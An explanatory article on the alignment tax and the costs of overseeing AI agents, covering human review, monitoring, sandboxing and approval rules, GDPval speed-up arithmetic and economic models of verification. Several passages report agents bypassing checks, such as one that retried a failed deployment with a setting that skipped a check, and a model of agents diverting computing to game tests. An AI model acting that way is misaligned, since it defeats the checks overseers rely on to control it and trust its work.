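# Oversight costs and the alignment tax in forecasts of AI productivity gains

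## What the alignment tax and oversight costs are

The alignment tax, which some writers call the safety tax, is the extra money, time and computing power used, or the performance lost, in making an AI system do what its overseers intend, compared with a system built or run without that requirement. Part of it comes before anyone uses the system, when developers train it further, test it and pay people to rate its answers. The rest, called oversight costs, comes while the system is working, when people review its output, other software monitors its actions, and rules block its access to certain files or make it wait for permission. Oversight costs matter more now that companies use AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and browsing the web. An agent that needs a person's approval every few minutes saves that person less time than one that does not, so a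 forecast of AI productivity gains depends on how large the oversight costs are and whether the forecaster subtracted them.

### Where the term comes from

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the idea of an alignment tax in a 2020 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*, to distinguish two strategies. One is to pay the tax, by persuading companies and governments to bear the extra cost or coordinating them so that they can. The other is to reduce it, by advancing kinds of algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. A high tax makes the first strategy very hard. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a rule forbids building anything better than 2010-level AI systems. Those systems cannot cause a catastrophe, but the rule would require giving up so much that many developers would ignore it.

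The early measurements used language models that are small and old by current standards. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave models of different sizes a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and compared test scores with and without it. On two Python programming tests, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. Prompting is about the lightest alignment method, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might reduce performance more.

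In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on examples written by people and on people's rankings of its answers, which produced InstructGPT. Scores fell on the question-answering tests SQuAD and DROP, on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag and on French-to-English translation, and the researchers called this loss an alignment tax. Mixing some of the original training text back in recovered most of the loss. The two main runs of extra training used 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself.

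Human raters also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On that measure the tax was negative, since the aligned model was the better product. The essay *the case for a negative alignment tax* builds on results like this. One commenter replied that the run-time cost looks certain to stay positive because users so often complain about refusals. Both claims can be right because they concern different parts of the tax.

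A tax figure also means little unless it comes with the level of safety achieved. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the complexity of implementing a technique as well as any loss of general capability. These definitions cover making a model and leave out the cost of supervising it at work, which Ouyang and colleagues mentioned only to say that having people supervise every task would be "prohibitively expensive".

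### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike made the most useful division of the tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he led alignment work at OpenAI. It resembles an earlier one in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, where Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether a safe system could match its rivals on performance, cost and release date.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. InstructGPT's lower test scores are one example. Another is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

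A development tax is the money and effort spent on aligning the model: researchers' time, computing and pay for human raters. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Its training runs took only about 2% as much computing, and staff and raters presumably account for much of the gap. He also thought most of this cost does not depend on the model's size.

A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one fit for release. OpenAI took about nine months to make GPT-3 fit for release. It later needed about three months for this work because it could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect the shorter delay to last, since more capable models would eventually need new alignment methods.

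He proposed a measure of the performance tax that converts easily into money. If the aligned model scores lower on some task and needs T% more computing at inference, when the finished model answers requests, to get back to the old score, the tax is T%. A common way to spend extra computing is "best-of-n", in which the model produces n answers and a scoring step keeps the best. If every task needs best-of-2, computing doubles and the tax is 100%.

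In his second example, 10% of tasks need best-of-4 and the rest need a single answer. He puts the tax at 40%, but it should be 30%. The unaligned model would also have produced one answer for each best-of-4 task, so only three of the four are extra. Total computing is therefore 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the original. In general, when a share s of tasks needs n attempts and the rest need one, the tax is s × (n − 1).

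The same arithmetic supports an argument in *can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, an online post that proposes using expensive, specialised agents only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. A safeguard that multiplies computing by ten adds 900% to the total if it covers every task, but 9% if it covers one task in a hundred. However, identifying that one task requires sorting all hundred.

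The acceptable size of the tax depends on the market. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for companies selling similar models, but that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research, because they compete with nobody. As a measure of oversight costs, his percentage leaves out human time and any losses that more computing cannot repair, such as when an agent fails at a task because a rule forbids it to touch a database.

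### Four costs of oversight

Developers incur the development tax roughly once per model, while oversight costs recur. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt draws a similar contrast between finding a solution to alignment, after which spending can stop, and giving up a steady share of resources forever. Recurring costs matter more for productivity, and the most important question about each oversight cost is whether it grows with the volume of AI work.

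Human review, a person checking an output or a proposed action before anyone relies on it, grows most directly. The user pays for it in time, or the employer pays in the wages of a colleague who does the checking. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) puts the expected cost of handling one case as

cost per case = c_A × (number of decisions) + (c_H − c_A) × (number of decisions sent to a person),

where c_A is the cost of a decision the system makes alone and c_H the higher cost of one that a person makes. The second term is the oversight cost. If the volume of work doubles and the share sent to people stays the same, it doubles too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives the right share from a comparison between the cost of reviewing one action and the harm to expect from letting it pass unreviewed.

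A system's accuracy score is a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems only 0.3 points apart in accuracy when working alone needed human review rates of 39.2% and 29.6% to reach the same 76% reliability target. More review does not always make a system safer. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that review quality can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. An overloaded reviewer may therefore cost as much as before and catch fewer problems.

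Automated monitoring replaces some of that labour with software, often another AI model, which inspects what a system reads, reasons or does. Its computing bill also rises with every action it inspects, but each inspection costs little compared with a person's time. The provider decides whether to charge customers for this computing. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company stopped charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's computing in August 2026. Anthropic now bears that cost, so a study of customers' spending would miss it.

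Monitoring also uses up human time through false alarms, the harmless actions it flags and a person must then examine. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI tuned an automated code reviewer with this in mind. The aim was to raise only findings with a high value of

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

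The first term is the chance that the finding is right times the cost it would save. The second is the cost of having someone verify it, and the third is the expected damage from a false alarm. The team accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more real faults so that it would report fewer false ones, reasoning that developers bypass a tool that gives too many false alarms. They described the goal as a "low safety tax", extending the term from training a model to monitoring its work.

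Sandboxing means running a system in a computing environment that limits which files, networks and tools it can reach. Whoever sets up and maintains the environment bears most of the burden. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. The burden therefore grows far more with the variety of tasks than with their number, since many similar tasks can share one sandbox.

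Restricted autonomy covers rules that bar a system from certain actions or make it wait for permission. Users lose time when the system waits, and the employer or client goes without the work it is barred from doing. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The number of interruptions grows with the volume of work, and OpenAI's researchers wrote of "large productivity costs". Nobody logs the hours an agent would have saved on a task it was never allowed to start, so restricted autonomy is the hardest of the four costs to measure. It may also be among the largest because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes, oversight can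 undermine the ability to work alone that makes agents attractive.

The people who decide how much oversight to apply do not always feel all of these costs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examined 17 developers who use software agents and found that money and computing mattered little in their decisions about oversight. Most of them worked at well-resourced technology firms, 12 at the same one, so a small company that pays for every token might behave differently.

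### Ordinary errors and unauthorised actions

People check AI work for quality and for safety. Quality checks catch errors such as a bug in code, a figure missing from a summary or a wrong clause cited in a contract. Safety checks catch behaviour that is harmful or that nobody authorised, such as deleting shared data, leaking a password or switching off a test that is blocking the task. Firms already check human work for quality, and they have reason to pay for it because they bear the cost of bad output. The harm from an unauthorised action can fall on outsiders, so firms have less reason to pay to prevent it.

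Checking quality and checking safety can also require different evidence. A reviewer can often judge quality from the finished product, but safety may depend on how the system produced it. In one case Anthropic describes, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with a setting that skipped the check. If the deployment had then worked, a reviewer who saw only the result would have found nothing wrong.

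In practice the same person often does both jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how an agent's user has to grant permissions, judge whether its choices are accurate and evaluate whether its steps are safe, while pursuing their own goal. A single failure can also be both an ordinary error and a safety failure, as when an honest mistake wipes a production database. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake about what the action will affect, hostile instructions planted in something it reads, and a goal of its own, which the company had not seen in practice. Trębacz and colleagues similarly want code review to catch serious flaws whether they arise "accidentally or intentionally".

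This makes quality costs and safety costs hard to separate. If a programmer spends twenty minutes reading an agent's code, timesheets don't record how much of that time went to looking for bugs and how much to looking for sabotage. In principle, the safety share is the reading that would stop if the programmer knew that the agent never exceeded its instructions, but firms don't record that. Most figures for human review therefore combine the two, and quality is probably the larger part. The costs of sandboxes and approval rules are easier to classify because these measures exist mainly for safety.

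### Gross gain, net gain and what to ask of a forecast

The gross gain is the time or money AI saves before oversight costs are subtracted. The net gain is what remains after subtracting those costs and the cost of redoing failed work. Suppose a task takes sixty minutes by hand and ten with AI, for a gross gain of fifty minutes. If checking takes twenty minutes and repairs take six on average, the net gain is twenty-four minutes.

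Oversight costs are measured against unconstrained deployment, in which the same system runs with no review, monitoring or limits on what it may do. Some existing products come close to this. Codex has a Full Access mode in which the computing environment enforces no rules, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Neither is fully unconstrained, because the models have still had safety training and someone may read the code later. Unchecked output may also be an unfair baseline because some of it is wrong, a question for the economics of verification.

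These definitions lead to three questions for any forecast of AI productivity gains:

1. Does it subtract the user's own checking, meaning the time that the person who asked for the work spends reading, testing and correcting it?
2. Does it subtract other people's review, such as that of the colleague who approves the code, the manager who signs the report or the compliance officer who reads both?
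3. Does it subtract monitoring and limits on autonomy, including computing, false alarms, sandbox maintenance, waiting, and work the system may not do?

A forecast can account for an oversight cost without naming it. If its data measure the time from when workers start a task until they hand in work they are satisfied with, that time already includes their own checking, and subtracting the checking separately would count it twice. The data do not cover the time a colleague spends reviewing the work afterwards or what the provider spends on monitoring.

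## How checking reduces the time saved on a task

Checking reduces the gross gain in two ways: the person spends time reading every result, and then more time redoing the bad ones. Suppose someone tries an AI system first, reviews what it produces, and does the whole task by hand if the result fails. Then

expected time = M + R + (1 − a) × H

where M is the time the system takes to generate a result, R is the time the person takes to review it, a is the acceptance rate and H is the time the person would need to do the task alone. Every task costs M + R. Only the share that fails, 1 − a, also costs H.

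Take a task that needs seven hours by hand, five minutes of generation and one hour of review. Without review the speed-up is 420 ÷ 5, or 84 times. With review, it depends on the acceptance rate:

| Acceptance rate | Generation and review (minutes) | Average redoing (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Net speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65 | 420 | 485 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 65 | 210 | 275 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 65 | 42 | 107 | 3.9 |
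| 99% | 65 | 4 | 69 | 6.1 |
| 100% | 65 | 0 | 65 | 6.5 |

Trying the AI saves time only if M + R is less than a × H, so the break-even acceptance rate is (M + R) ÷ H. Here that is 65 ÷ 420, or about 15%. Below that rate, AI slows the person down, as some trials with real workers have found.

At 50% acceptance, redoing failed work takes up most of the time, so a more reliable model saves a lot of it. At 99% acceptance, review takes 60 of the 69 minutes. A perfect model would save only four minutes, while halving the review time would save 30. Faster generation would help little, since even an instant result would raise the maximum speed-up only from 6.5 to 7 times.

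At 90% acceptance, review cuts the speedup from 84 times to 3.9 times, but the person still saves 313 minutes per task, three quarters of the gross gain of 415. Leaving out review would therefore be a moderate error for an employer who wants to know how many hours AI will free, but a more than twentyfold error for a forecaster who wants to know how many times faster a research team could work.

### GDPval's speed and cost figures

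In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to professional work. The GDPval benchmark, which OpenAI announced in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. In one task, shown on a 2026 conference poster about *GDPval*, a concierge at a private golf club must turn notes and screenshots into a formatted manual for handling reservations.

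For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The researchers used the model's win rate as the acceptance rate. An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task ($361 at median wages) and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt ($86).

OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". That comparison leaves out the time and cost of review. The paper's appendix compares such ratios with two others that include it. In "try once", the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task if it fails. In "try n times", the expert keeps requesting and reviewing new attempts, then does the work by hand if none succeeds.

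| Model | Win rate | Speed: no review | Speed: try once | Speed: try n times | Cost: no review | Cost: try once | Cost: try n times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

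GPT-5 produced results 90 times as fast as an expert, but it was 12% faster once review time was included. GPT-4o produced results the fastest of the four models, but an expert who used it would have lost time overall because of the review.

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, so generation and review together took 113.5 minutes, or 28% of the expert's 404. This 28% is the break-even rate, and it explains the pattern, because GPT-4o's win rate was far below it and o4-mini's was just above it. A second attempt is worthwhile only if the acceptance rate, a, is above the break-even rate, because each attempt takes another 113.5 minutes and saves a × 404 minutes on average. Retrying therefore made GPT-4o's result worse and GPT-5's better. With unlimited retries, the speed-up is the acceptance rate divided by the break-even rate, which for GPT-5 is 39 ÷ 28, or about 1.4.

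The retry figures assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. But a model that fails on a hard task will often fail on it again, so the figures overstate the time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the figures also leave out some savings, since an expert would improve the prompt after each failure and review the next attempt faster.

The price of the model also matters little here. GPT-5's generation cost is about 76 cents per task. One extra percentage point of acceptance saves $3.61 of expert labour, so a model that cost five times as much, about $3 more per task, would still save money overall if it failed on one fewer task in a hundred. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument when the company launched a more expensive model in September 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman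 Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, he told businesses to look at the price per task rather than per token, the unit of text that developers pay for.

### How far to trust the 12%

The researchers treat any work that loses to an expert's as unusable, which makes GPT-5's result look worse than it would be in many offices. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, they judged the work "bad" or "catastrophic" in about 29% of ratings, better than the human version in 23%, and acceptable but weaker in nearly half. A firm that rejected only the bad and catastrophic work would accept about 82% of GPT-5's output, and the formula would then give a speed-up of 2.2 rather than 1.12.

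The other choice is to assume that a failed attempt is worth nothing, so the expert starts from scratch. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, drops this assumption and lets repair time range from zero to that of a full redo. GPT-5's speed-up could then be anywhere from 1.12 to 3.56. The upper figure is 404 ÷ 113.5, so a perfect model would have the same speed-up if generation and review took as long.

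Patwardhan and colleagues also leave review time out of the human baseline, although they acknowledge that firms often review a professional's work. If the human version needed the same 109 minutes of review as the AI's, GPT-5's speed-up would rise to 1.2 and the maximum to 4.5. Only checking beyond what the firm would do anyway reduces the time saved by using AI.

Other limitations make the result look better than it should. The tasks are one-shot and fully specified, with the necessary files attached, whereas real work often starts with finding out what the client wants. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. They also assumed that reviewers catch every failure, and did not account for the harm from errors that reviewers miss, including catastrophic ones.

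The time estimates are rough too. Experts reported their own completion times, and colleagues then checked them. The 109 minutes is how long graders took to compare deliverables and write justifications, and a user may need more or less time to decide whether one document is good enough. The appendix gives a mean completion time of 9.5 hours (570 minutes) for the same 220 tasks, while the speed analysis uses 404 minutes. Using the longer time would raise GPT-5's ratio to about 1.24. The ratio stays far below 90 under all of these corrections.

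### Newer models and other tests

The models in that analysis date from 2025 or earlier, and acceptance has risen since. In the 2026 poster, the top model wins or ties roughly 74% of the time. The paper's 39.0% probably counts ties too, which would make it comparable with the 74%, because Aigazine, a minor outlet, reports 38.8% for GPT-5's wins and ties combined. With GPT-5's generation time and the same 109 minutes of review, 74% acceptance gives a speed-up of 1.85 for one try and 2.6 with unlimited retries. Nearly doubling the acceptance rate raises the one-try speed-up by about two thirds, while the maximum stays at 3.56.

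Better models can also be slower. Briefly's *OpenAI says its new GPT 5.2 set a 'new state-of-the-art score'* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.2 Thinking worked at more than 11 times the speed of experts. The paper's figure for GPT-5 was 90 times. If OpenAI measured both in the same way, GPT-5.2 Thinking could have taken up to 37 minutes to generate its output. Aigazine reports 70.9% wins and ties for that model. At that rate, the one-try speed-up would be about 1.5 if the expert waited for the output and about 1.8 if the expert did something else in the meantime.

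More recent GDPval results are harder to put into the formula. TechRepublic noticed that OpenAI left the benchmark out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points over the previous model but no absolute score. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval and publishes Elo ratings, which rank models against one another as chess ratings rank players. It rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These ratings show which model graders prefer, but they do not measure how often a client would accept the work.

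Acceptance rates also vary widely with the task and the standard. In October 2025 Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety tested AI agents on real freelance projects such as game development and data analysis. A reasonable client would accept the best system's work on 2.5% of them (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). At that rate, the person with the seven-hour task would lose almost an hour by trying the AI first. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but none of six newer models tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work met Epoch's standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% on its benchmark of difficult work in fields such as chip design and law. A forecast that applies GDPval's acceptance rate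 to a whole occupation is therefore likely to overstate the net gain.

### Amdahl's law

A job consists of many tasks, and AI may speed up only some of them. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 for machines with many processors, gives the effect on the whole. If a share s of the original working time stays at human speed and the rest goes k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k).

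If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, the whole job can never go more than ten times faster, however large k is. Suppose the other nine tenths consists of seven-hour tasks like the one above. A forecaster who used the gross speed-up of 84 would predict that the whole job goes 9 times faster. Using the net speed-up of 3.9, at 90% acceptance, the forecaster would predict that it goes 3 times faster.

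Review time also limits how much AI can speed up a single task. Lijo points out that the limit on GDPval's speed-up is Amdahl's law applied to checking. Review takes 27% of the time the expert would need for the task, so even instant and perfect generation could make the work at most 3.7 times faster. That limit rises only if review gets quicker, and economic models make different predictions about how verification costs will change.

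Running many AI systems in parallel doesn't remove the limit. A person who never waits for a result and never has to reject one can review eight of the seven-hour tasks in an eight-hour day, seven times as many as they could do by hand. Adding more agents would only lengthen the queue for review. The law also assumes a fixed mix of work. A firm that shifts towards tasks that need little review can do better than the law predicts, though its output will be different.

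### Skipping some of the checking

All these ceilings assume that someone reviews every result in full. Reviewing less can make work much faster, but the time saved can overstate the real saving. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other skims it, likes it and finishes in six. The extra 28 minutes are a real saving only if other people later spend less time than that dealing with the two wrong figures.

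The same comparison gives a rule for when to skip a review. Let c be the cost, in minutes, of a failure that nobody catches. Reviewing a result costs R, plus H if it fails. Skipping the review costs c if it fails. Review therefore pays when

c > H + R ÷ (1 − a).

For the seven-hour task at 90% acceptance, review is worthwhile if an uncaught failure results in more than 17 hours of lost work. At 99% acceptance, the threshold is 107 hours. Firms therefore have more reason to stop checking ordinary work as models improve.

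Sampling, where a person reviews only some of the results, falls between checking every result and checking none. If the person checks one result in five at 90% acceptance, the average time falls from 107 minutes to about 25 and the speed-up rises to 16.5, but 8% of all results go out with an undetected failure. When every result has the same known risk, under the rule above it is best to check either all of them or none. Random sampling is useful mainly for measuring a risk that is not known in advance.

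Measuring a low failure rate takes many samples. Lijo calculates that about 3 ÷ q checked results in a row without a failure are needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below q. In his example, a missed error wastes ten hours, a caught one takes ten minutes to fix, and looking for one takes five minutes on average. Checking is not worthwhile if the failure rate is below about 0.85%, but showing that the rate is that low takes 352 results without a failure on the same kind of task. The count would presumably have to be repeated for each new model.

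Guessing the error rate can lose more time than it saves. Lijo had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check short financial briefs against company filings. In one condition, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure, but the instructions gave the error rate as 3%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, it missed none. Based on the times given in the instructions, understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later damage. This was a small study of one model, and people may respond differently.

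Partial review can work better than random sampling because the reviewer can look first where errors are most likely. In the same experiment, one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, while catching all of them took nine lookups. Software can help reviewers choose where to look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food-aid programme, across 27 jurisdictions. Reviewers either gave the riskiest cases an ordinary check or combined these checks with five-minute checks of errors flagged by an AI system. When an ordinary check succeeded 80% of the time, both methods reached the target error rate in every jurisdiction, but ordinary review alone cost a median of 2.8 times as much.

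Tests that take little effort, such as running new code to check whether it works, help most when the model fails often. Suppose half of the results on the seven-hour task fail, and an automatic test catches four fifths of the failures without rejecting any good work. If the system keeps trying until a result passes, 83% of the results the person sees are good, and the speed-up doubles from 1.5 to 3. But the maximum speed-up barely changes, because the person still spends an hour reading each result that passes. Raising the maximum would require a test good enough to replace some of that reading.

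A check that replaces a review also has to be quick. *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, a 2026 case study, measured reviews done by AI models and found that 36 successful reviews took a median of 737 seconds. A 60-second check that made the review unnecessary would have saved time in all 36 cases, and a 900-second check in only four. The study left open whether any such check could safely replace a real approval. GDPval's automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%), but relying on it to release work unread would be risky.

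AI can also speed up the human reviewer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether requests for default judgments met the legal requirements. Default judgments are court rulings against defendants who have not responded. People with an AI assistant worked 24% to 34% faster and made fewer mistakes. If AI cut the hour of review in the seven-hour task by a similar proportion, the maximum speed-up would rise from 6.5 to between 8.3 and 9.4.

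These shortcuts suit quality checks better than safety checks, because an uncaught failure can do far more harm when an agent deletes shared data or leaks a password. Ordinary office work also has some failures this serious. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. These catastrophic failures made up nearly 2% of everything the model produced, and a reviewer who sampled one deliverable in five would miss four fifths of them.

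## Economic models of costly verification

The formulas for a single task take review time as given. In practice, a firm decides how much checking to pay for, and it may choose less when checking is expensive or when others bear the harm from mistakes. Economists have begun to model this decision. Their models show what would make oversight costs grow and whether it is right to treat those costs as a loss, but they cannot show how large the costs are because they rest on assumptions and illustrative numbers.

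### Which tasks people can afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in the economy. Verification in their model covers both quality and safety. The cost of having AI do the task is

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge).

Complexity here means how much someone would have to measure to know the right answer. Knowledge includes both public knowledge and a firm's own data. As computing power grows, this cost falls towards zero for every task. The cost of checking the result is

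cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience.

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a result is right. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often predict an outcome without waiting for it.

A firm gives a task to AI when the cost to automate is below the wage. It can afford to check the result when the cost to verify is below its verification budget, the most it will pay for checking. The two conditions sort tasks into four zones:

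| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper for AI to do | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Cheaper for people to do | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 10, the firm will pay up to $50 to check a result, and AI can do all three of these tasks cheaply:

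| Task | Feedback delay | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing code that will not compile | Under a second | Less than 1 cent | Safe industrial |
| Proving a theorem | 4 hours | $40 | Safe industrial |
| Choosing a start-up to invest in | 5 years (10,000 working hours) | $100,000 | Runaway risk |

Catalini and colleagues class mathematical proofs as easy to verify, because confirming an answer is much cheaper than understanding how the AI found it. But a proof that took specialists 500 hours to confirm would cost $5,000 to verify and fall into the runaway risk zone.

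The venture capital figure shows a weakness in the formula, since no investor spends 10,000 hours watching one start-up. Catalini and colleagues reply that the cost is mainly that of being responsible for a mistake nobody has found yet. But an investor can be responsible for thirty start-ups at once, and the price of bearing a risk normally depends on how much money is at stake, which the formula leaves out. The formula ranks tasks sensibly, with lower costs for those that have faster feedback, but its dollar amounts mean little.

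### Counting only verified work

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone. Catalini and colleagues count only that part of AI labour as productive:

productive routine work = human hours + verifiable share × AI labour.

Suppose AI costs less than human labour on 80 out of 100 tasks, and people can afford to check 50 of those 80. If firms spread AI labour evenly over the 80 tasks, and only labour on the tasks people can check counts towards output, then 62.5% of the AI labour counts. A forecaster who counted all of it would overstate AI's contribution by 60%.

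The other 37.5% produces nothing in the model, and some of it does damage. Let s be the verifiable share of the AI labour in use, and τ the degree to which agents do what people intend, from 0 to 1. If a unit of verified work is worth 1, one more unit of AI labour adds

s − (1 − τ) × (1 − s).

With s at 62.5% and τ at 0.7, the result is 0.51, about half of what the forecaster would have counted. If s falls below 23%, each additional agent makes the economy poorer.

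This rule is harsh on unchecked work, because even a perfectly aligned agent (τ = 1) adds nothing if nobody checks what it does. Yet a correct report is still correct if nobody reads it closely, and graders' ratings suggest that GPT-5's work on GDPval was acceptable about 82% of the time. Catalini and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that buyers who cannot tell careful work from careless work will pay less for both. This applies more to work that a firm sells than to work it uses itself. Their rule is most accurate where one failure can wipe out the gains from many successes.

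### Whether checking can keep up

The model's main prediction is that AI will become able to do far more than people can afford to check. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes human checking time as "fixed by biology", though in the paper itself, better tools can shorten the feedback delay. The court reviewers who worked 24% to 34% faster with an AI assistant are an example of how tools can help. But the cost of generating work can fall a hundredfold or more, so improvements of that size would slow the growth of the gap between AI output and human checking without closing it.

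A stronger objection is that much checking needs no person. Software tests, for example, can check thousands of changes a day. Catalini and colleagues respond by reclassifying a check as part of doing the task once it can run automatically. Only what machines cannot measure still counts as verification, so the claim that human verification does not scale becomes almost true by definition. The paper does not estimate how much checking is left for people, which is what matters for a forecast.

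Catalini and colleagues expect the remaining checks to become more expensive because people will lose the experience they need to do them. In the simplified model, experience settles at

experience = (hours of routine work + hours of practice) ÷ rate at which skill fades.

If AI takes over half of these hours, experience halves and the cost to verify doubles. This prediction assumes fixed wages. Elsewhere in the paper, Catalini and colleagues suggest that experts' pay may rise faster than their experience. Under the formula, each check by a more experienced expert would then cost more, so a loss of experience would make verification cheaper. For the prediction to hold, scarcity would have to push up the pay of the remaining experts.

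*The Institutional Window* (2026) derives the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skills:

minimum share = g ÷ (f × p + g),

where p is the AI's failure rate, f is how fast people learn from its failures and g is how fast their skills fade. If f is ten times g, people must do half the cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. For radiology, the paper puts the share at more than nine in ten.

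These figures assume that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. If they learned half as much from checking a correct answer as from catching a failure, the two shares would be about 15% and 17%. More reliable AI would still require more human practice, as the paper points out, but only slightly more.

Firms could also have AI check AI, which costs little beyond the computing itself. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the system it checks will miss the same errors. They model this as a penalty that makes agents drift from human intent much faster when AI does the checking. They assume the penalty is large rather than estimating it.

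Shared blind spots make an AI check weaker, but not necessarily useless. Suppose 10% of results contain an error. A checker that missed one error in five would let errors through in 2% of results. If shared blind spots made it miss three in five, that would rise to 6%, which is worse than a good human reviewer but better than no check. But a firm that believes the 2% figure may give the system riskier work. Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence. It is a better argument against replacing human reviewers with AI than against using AI to check work that nobody reviews now.

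### Agents that divert computing capacity

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models safety checks in isolation. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, but the paper gives the author's own views. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, and an agent can divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as trying to pass a test without solving the problem the test was for. Ordinary failures, like an unsuccessful attempt to fix a bug, do not count as diversion.

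Each agent chooses the diverted amount, b, that maximises

m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b ÷ b₀).

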